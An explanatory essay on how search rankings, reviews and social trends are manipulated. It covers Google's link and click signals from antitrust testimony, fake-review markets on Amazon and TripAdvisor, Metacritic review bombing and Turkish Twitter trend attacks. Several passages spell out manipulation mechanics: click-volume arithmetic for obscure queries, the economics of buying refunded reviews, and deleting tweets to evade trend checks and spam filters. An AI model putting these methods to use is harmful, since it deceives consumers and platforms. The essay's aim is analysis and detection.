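Once Google began demoting sites for bad links, attackers could buy spam links to a competitor's site in the hope that Google would demote it, a tactic sometimes called Google bowling. In October 2012, Google began letting owners disown links they didn't want. But it updated Penguin only occasionally, so a site that had cleaned up its links might wait many months to recover. In September 2016, Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system, where it works continuously and discounts spam links instead of demoting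 the whole site. This weakened Google bowling. It also lowered the risk for spammers promoting their own sites, who would lose what they had spent on links if they failed, but not their existing position.

Since December 2022, Google has also used its AI-based spam detector, SpamBrain, to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. PageRank also seems to have changed. Kim's notes describe it as a measure of a page's distance "from a known good source" that contributes to Google's score for page quality. Under Cheng and Friedman's theorem, an asymmetric measure like this is preferable, because fake pages that link only to one another stay far from any trusted source.

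A spammer can still take over a page that already has good links. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, said in a court affidavit that spammers commonly buy or hack legitimate websites and replace their content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). In March 2024, Google added a rule against buying expired web addresses to exploit their old reputations.

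Links also don't guarantee good content. Kim started Google's page quality team around 2008, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and publishing thousands of articles on each topic. He said on the 2025 call that people still complain about quality and that AI makes the problem worse.

### What Navboost and Glue record

Most public information about Google's use of clicks comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that went to trial in 2023. In August 2024, the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. One issue was how much Google had gained from the additional user data, so its engineers had to explain how the company used it.

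Navboost, the table of clicks that Eric Lehman described in court, dates from 2005 or earlier. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* summarises the testimony of Nayak, Google's vice president of search. The table covered 18 months of clicks before 2017 and 13 months afterwards. Google keeps separate versions for different locations and for mobile and desktop searches. Kim's notes describe the click signal as how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results, so a bot that clicks and leaves immediately might do little to raise a page's ranking.

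Glue extends this approach to the rest of the results page, including maps, images and news. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists the data behind it:

- the text and language of the query, and the user's location and type of device
- the web results and other features that Google showed
- the user's clicks, the results they hovered over, and how long they stayed on the results page
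- Google's interpretation of the query, including spelling corrections and its most important terms

Glue combines these reactions into a common measure that Google can use to compare a web page with, say, a row of pictures. It helps determine whether the pictures appear and where. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), the trial slides of an expert witness who disputed the analysis of Google's own expert, also describes a faster version called Instant Glue. This version uses only the last 24 hours of data, with a delay of about ten minutes. An internal Google slide gave the example of a search for "nice pictures". On the day of the terrorist attack in Nice, people who typed those words wanted news and pictures from the city, so Instant Glue would remove the usual row of images.

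### How clicks enter the ranking

According to Nayak, Google ranks pages in stages. It first finds tens of thousands of pages that match the query, mainly by the words they contain. Its core algorithms, including Navboost, reduce these to several hundred. Machine learning models then adjust the scores of the remaining pages. Google runs one of these models, RankBrain, on only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds would take too much computation.

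A page has no Navboost data for a query until Google has shown it and someone has clicked on it, so clicks are a less flexible tool for manipulation than links. A Google bomb could make a page rank for words it didn't contain, but people who want to add clicks first need the page to appear somewhere in the results.

According to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google builds its main signals by adding up the logarithms of raw signals. If it treats click counts this way, an increase from 10 to 20 clicks adds as much to a page's score as an increase from 10,000 to 20,000. Engineers also fit curves and choose thresholds for each signal, according to Kim's notes. The public versions of the exhibits don't include those curves, so nobody outside Google can calculate how many false clicks would move a page up one place.

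As with Google bombs, obscure queries are the easiest to manipulate, because there is less genuine data to outweigh the false searches. For a query that people make 20 times a month, 13 months of logs contain 260 searches, and someone who added ten false searches a day would match that total in 26 days. For a query with a million searches a month, the logs contain 13 million, and ten false searches a day over the same 13 months would add only about 4,000, or 0.03%. These figures assume that Google counts the false searches at all.

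Smaller search engines have less genuine data to dilute false clicks. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that 13 months of Google's user data equals more than 17 years of Bing's. Google therefore collects about 16 times as much data in the same period, so the same number of false clicks would make up about 16 times as large a share of Bing's data.

Google also checks its use of clicks against human judgement. It employs about 16,000 people to rate search results, and it sets Navboost's parameters to produce rankings that they rate highly, according to a table in Oard's slides. If false clicks spoiled results across many queries, the ratings would probably fall and engineers would reduce the weight of clicks. But an attack on one local business would have almost no effect on the average rating.

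Clicks also help train some of Google's models, including RankEmbed. The Gemini assistant can look up pages with a fast search system based on RankEmbed, so false clicks might indirectly affect which pages Gemini uses. The court found that Google doesn't use click data to pre-train the models behind Gemini.

### What Google told the public about clicks

For years, Google staff played down the role of clicks. In 2015, when Navboost had been in use for about ten years, Sullivan asked Google's Gary Illyes whether the ranking algorithm used clicks. Illyes answered that Google used them mainly to evaluate experiments, and sometimes to personalise results. He said that using them directly in ranking "would not make too much sense with that noise", and mentioned the search marketer Rand Fishkin as someone who hired people to click.

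Lehman, who had worked at Google for 17 years, was more open at the 2023 trial, where he said, "Pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings," as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*. A government lawyer asked him about one of his slides, which told employees not to discuss the use of clicks in search. He replied that staff tried to avoid confirming that user data affected rankings.

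The evidence for his reason is weaker. A reporter for Big Tech on Trial, which covered the hearings, wrote that Google apparently didn't want people to think they could use SEO to manipulate the results, but admitted to not taking great notes on this part. The explanation is plausible because it fits Nayak's remark that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

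An internal presentation, *Unified Click Prediction*, describes something closer to that practice. It proposes predicting which results users will click, boosting those results, and then correcting problems with quality and relevance. "We have done this for years," one slide says, according to Search Engine Land. Nayak's statement is consistent with this if he meant that Google doesn't rely on predicted clicks alone, which the presentation warns would promote clickbait and demote official pages. But the slides are better evidence of how important clicks were when Google's staff wrote them, because they were meant for colleagues who worked on ranking, whereas Nayak was speaking to an expert witness for Google during a lawsuit.

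### Spam in the remedies case

In September 2025, the court ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. These competitors would get one snapshot of information about the pages in Google's index, including a spam score for each page so they could avoid collecting worthless pages. They would also get the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice. The court refused to make Google disclose its quality and popularity signals. The plaintiffs hadn't asked for the models Google builds from the user data.

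Google appealed, and Reid wrote in a January 2026 affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity." She argued that if a competitor leaked the spam scores, spammers could use them to find sites that Google considered low-risk, then buy or hack those sites.

Google had a commercial reason to say this, since it didn't want to share the data, but the argument has some merit. Someone who can see every page's score can test which changes lower a page's score without knowing the formula. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a defence works, and a defence that needs secrecy may fail as soon as someone leaks the details. A page's distance from a trusted source is harder to manipulate, even when spammers know it is used, because they still have to get a link from that source or a page near it.

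Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reported that Google had asked to postpone sharing the data until after its appeal. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the judge refused in May because the sharing was still months away and neither side could yet point to concrete harm, but he left Google free to ask again. The Justice Department and Google have since asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

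### Yandex's rule against simulated visits

The Russian search engine Yandex discusses click manipulation more openly. Its *Imitation of user actions* bans using software to imitate visits from search engines, paying people to search for a phrase and follow a particular link, and offering either as a service. Yandex can lower the ranking of an offending site or of certain sections of it. It lifts the restriction once the owner has fixed the problem and the company's algorithms have confirmed that the false visits have stopped.

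Yandex has this rule because people try to manipulate user behaviour, and the ban on hired people suggests that manipulators don't rely only on bots. Real people with ordinary browsers are harder to detect than bots, but they cost more. The rule doesn't show how many sites Yandex catches or misses.

A penalty for false visits carries the same risk as Penguin's original penalty for bad links, because a rival could send false visits to a competitor's site to get it penalized. Yandex tells owners to check their own site and the agencies they employ, and offers a support chat for questions, but an owner whose rival bought the visits would have nothing to fix. Ignoring suspicious visits would avoid this problem, but it would let a guilty owner keep trying without a penalty.

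### How often click manipulation succeeds

Sworn testimony and internal documents are strong evidence that Google uses clicks. They contain almost nothing about how often fake clicks work, because the case was about competition. Lawyers wanted to know how much user data Google had and how much that data helped, and had little reason to ask what share of it was fake.

The closest thing to a measurement in the case is an experiment by Google's expert Edward Fox, who tested how search quality changed when Google retrained six parts of its ranking system with less user data. Human raters' scores differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, while the gap between Google and Bing was 3.9 points. Oard objected that Google had retrained only some of the relevant parts, that rare queries showed a larger effect, and that raters can miss whether results are up to date.

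Fox's result doesn't rule out successful false-click attacks on individual searches. The experiment removed click data without falsifying any, and it averaged the effect over many queries. According to Nayak's testimony, even removing the whole of Wikipedia from Google would lower the same measure by only about half a point.

Search marketers have tried to test click manipulation directly, typically by asking followers or hired workers to search for a phrase and click on a chosen result, then watching whether it rises. These tests are weak evidence because rankings change all the time and most tests have no similar pages for comparison. A public request can also lead people to write about the page and link to it. Testers who click on the result themselves may see it rise only in their own personalised results, as Illyes pointed out. Marketers are also more likely to publish a dramatic success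 than a test in which nothing happened, especially if they sell advice on how to rank.

A better test would start with a hundred pages that already rank low for different obscure queries. The researcher would choose fifty at random to receive false clicks, keep the test secret, and check the rankings of all hundred from fresh browsers for several months. This would cover the period in which Google might detect the clicks. Another 13 months of checks would show what happens as the clicks drop out of Navboost's table.

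## Ratings and reviews: fake reviews and review bombing

Reviews of a hotel or a blender are public, unlike Google's click logs, but fake ones are hard to identify because the people who write them try to sound like customers. Extreme opinions aren't a reliable sign, since customers who loved or hated something are also especially likely to post. Accidents occasionally expose fake reviewers, as in February 2004, when an error on Amazon's Canadian site displayed the identities of its book reviewers. Some turned out to be the books' own authors and publishers, as Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier recount in *Promotional Reviews* (2014).

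Researchers have also tried to recognise fakes by their wording. In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake five-star hotel reviews and found that real reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. But the hired writers had never visited the hotels, as Mayzlin and colleagues point out, and an employee who posts a fake review knows the layout well. Language models make wording even less useful. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can distinguish real product reviews from fakes written by these models. Economists have therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on judging each review's text.

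### An open site and a closed one

In 2011, anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months, so posting a fake review meant paying for a room and leaving a credit card record. Mayzlin and colleagues collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels listed on both sites, all in medium-sized and large US cities.

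The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of its reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. Fakes could explain this gap, but so could differences between the people who use the two sites. Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap was larger where someone had more to gain from posting fakes. If the gap in the share of one- and two-star reviews were, for example, 10 percentage points for isolated hotels and 15 for similar hotels with a rival next door, differences between the sites' users couldn't easily explain the extra 5 points, because both groups review both kinds of hotel.

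They expected independent hotels with small owners to cheat the most, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but getting caught may hurt all of a company's hotels. For example, after an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

| Characteristic of the hotel | Estimated change in TripAdvisor's share of reviews relative to Expedia's |
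|---|---|
| Has another hotel within 500 metres | One- and two-star reviews: +3.0 points |
| Has a neighbour that is independent | One- and two-star reviews: a further +1.7 points |
| Has a neighbour whose owner has several hotels | One- and two-star reviews: −2.5 points |
| Is independent | Five-star reviews: +2.4 points |
| Has an owner with several hotels | Five-star reviews: −3.1 points |

The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. On these estimates, a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The independent hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

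The evidence is stronger for negative fakes than for positive ones. Guests usually can't tell who owns the hotel next door, so TripAdvisor's users have no obvious reason to care about its ownership more than Expedia's do. Accounting for details such as a hotel's age, class and location barely weakened the neighbour effects but roughly halved the five-star effects. Other differences between the hotels, which Mayzlin and colleagues couldn't measure, might explain some of the rest.

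The method also can't give a total. If every hotel on TripAdvisor had bought 20 fake reviews, the comparison between hotels would show nothing.

### Yelp's filter as a measure of cheating

Yelp, a review site for local businesses, uses an algorithm to filter out suspicious reviews. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the filtered reviews, about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fake ones. According to Alabama Public Radio (2013), which described the study before publication, restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake praise. Restaurants with more local competition might post fake praise for themselves and fake attacks on their rivals. Chains cheated less, probably because Yelp matters less to them.

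These results agree with the hotel study about independents and competition, but they depend on the filter making few systematic mistakes. If it distrusts people who have posted only one review, and independent restaurants attract more of these reviewers, those restaurants will look more dishonest than they are. The hotel study may have a similar problem. The share of TripAdvisor reviews written by one-time reviewers was 8.8 percentage points higher at independent hotels than at chains, and Mayzlin and colleagues acknowledge that genuine customers could account for this.

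### Watching sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) observed the trade directly. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Sellers asked for long reviews with photos and told recruits to wait ten days before posting. Because the recruits had bought the product, Amazon labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase", so a comparison like the one between Expedia and TripAdvisor would not detect them.

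Fake reviews can pay for themselves quickly. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the $25, pays about $2.40 in sales tax and PayPal fees, and receives $23 from Amazon, which keeps an 8% commission. Including the cost of making the product, the review costs about $19.40. A genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays off if it leads to 2.4 more sales. In general, for a product whose gross margin is a share λ of its price, the break-even number is

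(1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08).

If the same product costs $20 to make, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the seller needs 8.1 more sales. The trade therefore favours products that are cheap to make relative to their price. Fake attacks on rivals cost almost nothing on TripAdvisor, but this trade discourages them because the attacker would have to pay full price for a rival's product and would share the benefit with every other competitor.

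Research assistants identified about 1,500 products in these groups between October 2019 and June 2020, and He and colleagues tracked the products on Amazon. When recruiting began, the average rating of a product's new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results. The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks, and sales fell after recruiting ended, but the products kept most of their gain in search position for at least two months after the last Facebook post.

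Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these changes don't show that the reviews caused the sales. A better test came in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, so 74 products whose sellers started recruiting reviewers around then gained little from it. He and colleagues compared these with products whose sellers had recruited at other times, matched on characteristics such as age and number of reviews. Amazon's best-selling product has a sales rank of 1, so a lower number is better. The sales rank of products caught in the purge rose by about 22%, while that of the others fell by about 16%.

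This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but the purge happened just as the pandemic was changing what people bought. The calculation removes weekly changes that affected all products equally, and the difference disappeared when He and colleagues tested false purge dates four weeks earlier and later. Even so, with only 74 products in the comparison group, unusual demand for a few of them could have affected the result.

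### Who buys fake reviews, and who loses

Some theorists have argued that fake reviews might do no harm. In a 2006 model by Dellarocas, sellers of good products can gain the most from fake reviews, which then steer customers towards quality, as advertising would. If that were true on Amazon, the ratings of products with fake reviews should have held up after the sellers stopped buying them.

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose most for new products, passing 20% among those that had been on sale for under 60 days when recruiting began. Some of these reviewers may have been trying to lower a rating they considered inflated, but that also suggests the product was worse than they had expected from its rating.

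Businesses that cheated on Yelp had weak reputations, but most of the Amazon products didn't. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4 average. Sellers began recruiting in the first week on sale for only 17 of the 1,500 products, so most weren't simply trying to get a first few reviews.

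Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and about 19% more text than those it kept, which matches what sellers had asked recruits to write. Amazon therefore seems to have been good at identifying fakes, but slow to delete them. The median time from posting to deletion was 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six days. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp was less likely to filter longer reviews, so a rule based on review length that works on one site could fail on another.

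### Tracing the reviewers

Sellers can get new review text more easily than new reviewers. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, a researcher who collected data from the Facebook groups explains that products with fake reviews have to get them from a relatively small number of people. These products therefore share more reviewers than usual and form clusters in the network of products and reviewers.

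*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) combines this idea with a search for distorted ratings. It uses the first 300 reviews of each of 31,247 home and kitchen products on Amazon, and repeats the analysis on 21,409 electronics products. Requiring 300 reviews gives the method plenty of data but excludes many of the products most likely to need checking. At least three-quarters of the products in the Facebook study had fewer than 170 reviews when their sellers started recruiting.

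Review sellers can adapt to network detection by using each account less often. Osborne (2026) concludes in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that review brokers have kept up with better detection by developing better ways to evade it. Some now run specialised websites that coordinate people or bots, in addition to Facebook groups.

### Review bombs on Metacritic

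Review bombs are much easier to spot than bought reviews but harder to interpret. The best-documented case is *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game that Sony released on June 19, 2020. Some players objected to its female leads and its gay and lesbian characters, which trailers had partly revealed. According to press reports, a group of them planned the review bomb before the release. For *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) collected 65,466 written reviews of the game, posted over about 40 days on Metacritic, a site that publishes critics' and users' scores side by side.

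The study covered the 51,120 reviews in English, about 20,000 of which appeared in the first four days. The game's user score began below 5 out of 10, then rose as a second crowd arrived to defend the game. It settled at 5.7, still below the typical score of about 7. About 70% of ratings were 0, 1 or 10, and the tens gradually overtook the zeros. Some defenders wrote that the game didn't deserve a 10, but that they had given it one to offset the review bombing.

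Most of these reviewers appear to have been real people. Cantone and colleagues looked for signs of fakery, such as nearly identical usernames and copied text, and found them in 1,722 reviews, or about 3%. Their checks would have missed carefully written fakes, and Metacritic may already have deleted other fakes before the researchers collected their data. About 79% of the accounts had never reviewed anything else on the site, but this was true of both attackers and defenders. Accounts with earlier reviews gave the game a lower average score (4.63) than new accounts did (5.15), whereas one would expect the reverse if the bombers had mainly used throwaway accounts.

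Cantone and colleagues also searched the reviews for words associated with particular themes. A review could fit several of them.

| Theme | Reviews | Average score | Share scoring 0 or 1 | Share scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 55% | 15% |
| Gay, lesbian and transgender people | 5,039 | 4.20 | 43% | 24% |
| Other people's honesty or motives | 20,060 | 5.93 | 27% | 39% |
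| Technical and artistic details | 36,547 | 5.06 | 34% | 30% |

Far more reviews discussed the honesty of other reviewers or critics than mentioned politics. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews that discussed technical and artistic details still gave an extreme score. Some of these reviewers may have described the graphics or the story to disguise a political motive, but others may have felt strongly about the game itself.

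### How bombed games differ from ordinary ones

*A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2024) looked for review bombing among PC games released between 1995 and 2023. It counted a game as possibly bombed if users' average score was at least 4 points below the critics'. The 68 games that met this test had an average of 777 user reviews each in English, compared with 80 for the other 5,152 games. Gaps this large were very rare before about 2010 and became much more common from 2015 or 2016. The largest was for an expansion of *The Division 2*, which critics gave 7.9 and users 0.9. No game had a user score 4 or more points above the critics' score.

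He then trained a model to recognise bombing from the words of a review, treating scores of 1 or below for these games as bombing. It agreed with this labelling 88% of the time but missed 27% of the reviews labelled as bombing. The words most indicative of bombing named companies such as Blizzard, or concerned money, broken promises and remakes of childhood favourites. Words about politics or sexuality weren't among them, so the campaign against *The Last of Us Part II*, which was available only on PlayStation at the time, may be a poor guide to review bombs in general.

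This method identifies unusually angry reviews, but it can't establish that anyone coordinated them. Critics may overrate a game, or play it under better conditions than customers do. The high number of reviews may also have an innocent explanation, since most of the 68 games came from big studios with many customers. Two games that Coronado-Blázquez discusses show how different the causes of low scores can be:

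- *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in 2020 with severe technical problems and received extremely low user scores. After three years of updates, its average was 7.1.
- Two-thirds of the reviews of *Overwatch 2* were in Chinese, and 97% of those were negative. Blizzard's agreement with its Chinese partner had ended, so players in China had lost access to their accounts.

A rule that deleted every sudden wave of bad scores would have hidden useful information in both cases. Anyone considering *Cyberpunk 2077* in its first week needed to know that it barely worked on some machines. The complaints about *Overwatch 2* were just as relevant to players in China, but had little relevance to players in Canada.

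### Protest against information

Defenders of mass negative reviews argue that a rating doesn't have to be about technical quality. Cantone and colleagues distinguish judgements of fact, such as whether a game crashes, from judgements of value, such as whether its maker behaves ethically. Some customers care about both, and a review page is one of the few places where a company's other customers will see their complaint. Deleting these reviews can make the platform seem to side with the company, especially if the campaign is already in the news.

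Deleting only the value judgements is also hard. Reviews that combined moral and technical points were among the richest in vocabulary, so removing them would discard some of the most careful writing on the page. Review bombers could also avoid deletion by leaving out their real objections and complaining about the controls instead.

The case against review bombing is that an average can't convey all these messages at once. If players would normally give a game an 8, but half of its ratings are zeros from protesters, its average falls to 4, below that of a mediocre game nobody has attacked. A counter-campaign may raise the average again, but it doesn't restore the lost information. The final 5.7 for *The Last of Us Part II* looks like the score of a game that most people found average, although most reviewers gave it an extreme score. People who never bought the product can also join in,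 and they may outnumber those who did.

Each argument is right about a different part of the page, one about the review text and the other about the score. Readers can see the objection in the text of a protest review and decide whether they share it. The score mixes that objection with everything else and leaves out the explanation, as does any ranking that uses the score. The case against deleting the text is therefore much stronger than the case against leaving some scores out of an average. Valve's approach on Steam is consistent with this, since it excludes off-topic review bombs from the score but keeps the reviews.

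### Telling the two apart

A platform could judge what a wave of ratings means partly by using Mayzlin and colleagues' method to compare a game's ratings on an open site with those in a shop where only owners can review it. If scores fall equally in both, the anger is probably widespread among customers. If they fall only on the open site, most of it probably comes from people who never bought the game. These people may still be sincere, since refusing to buy is the point of a boycott, but they can't say much about how the game plays.

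Later reviews can also help distinguish a real fault from a campaign. When people who arrive months after the controversy make the same complaint, as Valve found for some games, the first wave was probably describing a real fault. The scores for *Cyberpunk 2077* recovered after its updates, which suggests that the original low scores reflected real faults. A score that recovers without any change to the product is more consistent with a temporary campaign.

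The clearest evidence of manipulation is a reviewer's admission that they gave a score they don't believe in. The defenders of *The Last of Us Part II* who gave it a 10 while saying it deserved less were trying to change the average, and so was a reviewer quoted by Coronado-Blázquez who had come "to help that score get lower". A forum post with voting instructions would show that people coordinated, though many of them might have given the same score anyway.

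Other common clues are weak. A new account may belong to a real customer writing a first review. Ordinary products often get extreme scores, and a cheated customer can sound as angry as a troll.

### What removal counts leave out

Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, reported removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It removed 4.5 million, or 7.4%, in 2024 and 6.1% in 2023, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. Amazon says it uses software and expert investigators to stop fake reviews before customers see them. A study by He and colleagues found many that customers could have seen for weeks, although its data are from 2019 and 2020.

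Trustpilot removed 73% more reviews in 2025 than in 2024, while submissions rose by only about 15%. People may have posted more fakes, or Trustpilot may have become better at finding them or removed more reviews by mistake. The company presented the 2024 increase in removals as a sign of improving technology, and has since warned that dishonest users are scaling up their efforts with AI.

Trustpilot also says that its automated systems catch more than 90% of the fakes. This is easy to misread as the share of all fake reviews that it finds. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* gives the equivalent figure for 2024 more precisely: software took down 90% of the 4.5 million reviews that Trustpilot removed. The figure leaves out the fakes that nobody noticed, and their number makes a large difference to what readers see. If every review that Trustpilot removed in 2025 really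 was fake, the same 7.8 million removals would fit any of these situations:

| Share of fakes that Trustpilot removed | Fakes submitted | Fakes left on the site | Fakes as a share of the remaining reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 million | 0.9 million | 1.4% |
| 70% | 11.1 million | 3.3 million | 5.4% |
| 50% | 15.6 million | 7.8 million | 12.5% |

Some suspicious reviews get through. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the consumer organisation Which? found a business with a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, even though Trustpilot had already posted an alert about the business's misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed another business had written 91% of its five-star reviews. That alone doesn't prove the reviews were fake, since the figure for *The Last of Us Part II* was similar, but Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from the businesses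 involved after Which? contacted it.

A platform may also have little reason to look harder for fake reviews, because fake praise can increase sales and a marketplace takes a commission on each sale. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, according to Osborne, but the Bureau hasn't made any finding against the company.

To measure how many fake reviews a platform misses, a researcher needs to know how many were posted. Even He and colleagues' figure of 43% doesn't provide this, because it is a share of all the reviews those products received, including genuine ones. The NATO researchers bought a known number of fake likes and comments and counted how many survived. Someone could do the same with reviews of an invented business, buying from several sellers so that the result didn't depend on one seller's skill. The test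 would have to be small and brief, because real customers might believe the reviews.

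## Votes, trends and engagement farming on social and streaming platforms

Attackers on Twitter (now X) found a signal that kept working after they deleted it. A fake review, by contrast, helps a seller only while it stays up, so a platform can limit the harm by removing it.

### Trends made from deleted tweets

Twitter's trends list showed which words and hashtags were suddenly popular in a country or worldwide, and the company updated it every five minutes. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers put slogans on the Turkish list. An attacker who controlled hundreds of accounts had each one post a single tweet containing the slogan. According to *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), the accounts usually posted within the same minute and deleted most of the tweets within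 ten minutes. The slogan appeared on the list anyway, and real users often began to post about it.

The method worked because Twitter's algorithm counted recent tweets without checking whether they still existed. If 500 accounts posted a slogan at 5:11 p.m. and deleted it by 5:14, the 5:15 update still counted all 500 tweets. In 71% of the 1,650 fake trends that Elmas and colleagues could time precisely, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the slogan reached the trends list.

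Deletion also hid the attack from people who might have reported it as spam. Anyone who clicked on a new trend found almost nothing there, so a betting site that had paid for the trend could post first and get all the attention.

To get past Twitter's spam filter, the attackers added random dictionary words to each slogan, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Elmas and colleagues used these odd phrases to detect fake trends in a public 1% sample of tweets that included notices of deletions. They counted a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets of this kind, equivalent to about 400 across Twitter, and if the attackers had deleted more than 45% of such tweets. On trends the researchers had labelled by hand, the rule flagged no genuine trends and missed about 1% of the fake ones.

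By this rule, attackers used 108,682 accounts to push 32,895 trends between June 2015 and September 2019. They made up only 6.6% of Turkey's top-50 lists, but attackers aimed for the top places, which most people see. The daily averages for the summer of 2019 were much higher there:

| Trends list | Fake share of the top 5 | Fake share of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| World | 13.7% | 19.7% |

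The share of fake trends in Turkey's top five peaked at 68.4%, four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. All the fake trends on the worldwide list came from Turkey. Elmas and colleagues found no clear case of the same method in other countries, though attackers there may have used different ones.

The attacks seem to have created most of these trends, not just boosted them. In 90.6% of cases, deleted tweets made up at least half of the tweets about the slogan before it reached the list. The typical fake trend reached the list about five minutes after its tweets, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. It then stayed for 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten. Elmas and colleagues estimate that about 95% of attacks succeeded, but they probably missed many failures because a small attack would leave too few tweets in a 1% sample to notice.

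### Who bought the trends, and what Twitter did

Most of the attackers were selling a service. Of 6,566 slogans that trended in 2019, 2,131 were advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals to the government, such as demands for jobs for food engineers. Another 802 were political. One group of 4,845 accounts promoted 80 slogans for Turkey's governing party and 80 for its main rival, so supporters of both parties were probably customers.

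Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 of the accounts and judged that 486 had a human owner who was still using the account, probably without knowing that someone else was too. Of the 13 such owners they reached, some hadn't known about the hijacking, while others felt helpless or didn't think it mattered because the attackers deleted the tweets so quickly. To see how the hijacking worked, the researchers signed up their own account for a free-follower scheme. The account sent 563 attack tweets in six months.

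Fake trends can prompt genuine public debate. In September 2018, attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Twitter's trending list for Turkey, where it drew wide attention. Several academic studies later treated the hashtag as spontaneous public feeling because the tweets that had launched it were gone.

Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019, and the company acknowledged that they were happening. After a second report in June 2020, it promised to pass the details to the relevant team. By July 2020, Twitter had suspended at least 27,731 of the accounts involved, but attackers could replace lost accounts as long as the method worked. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

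Twitter could have removed deleted tweets from the count before each update. Attackers would then have had to leave their tweets up, where users could report them and the owners of hijacked accounts would notice them. Twitter may have been filtering some of this activity from the tweet counts it published, which were lower for fake trends than for other trends even though the fake trends had more tweets in the researchers' sample.

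### Votes on Digg and Reddit

Digg, founded in 2004, let users vote links onto its front page, and has failed twice after trouble with those votes. Early users could also "bury" a link they disliked. In August 2010, the news site AlterNet reported that about a hundred conservative users had been coordinating through a mailing list to bury articles from particular people and websites. This was brigading, because the users were real people voting as they wished, unlike the Turkish bots.

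Later that month, Digg launched a redesign that dropped the bury button and let publishers submit their articles automatically. Angry users organised their own voting bloc and voted links to Reddit, Digg's main rival, onto the front page. Many left for Reddit, and Digg's owners sold the site in 2012. Readers who discussed Digg's history under Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) mostly blamed its decline on the redesign, not the voting blocs.

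In 2025, Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, bought the site back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They opened a public test version on January 14, 2026, and closed it two months later. In a closing letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had arrived at once because Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority", meaning that links from Digg could help other sites rank in Google. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and bought outside detection tools, but could no longer trust that its votes and comments came from people.

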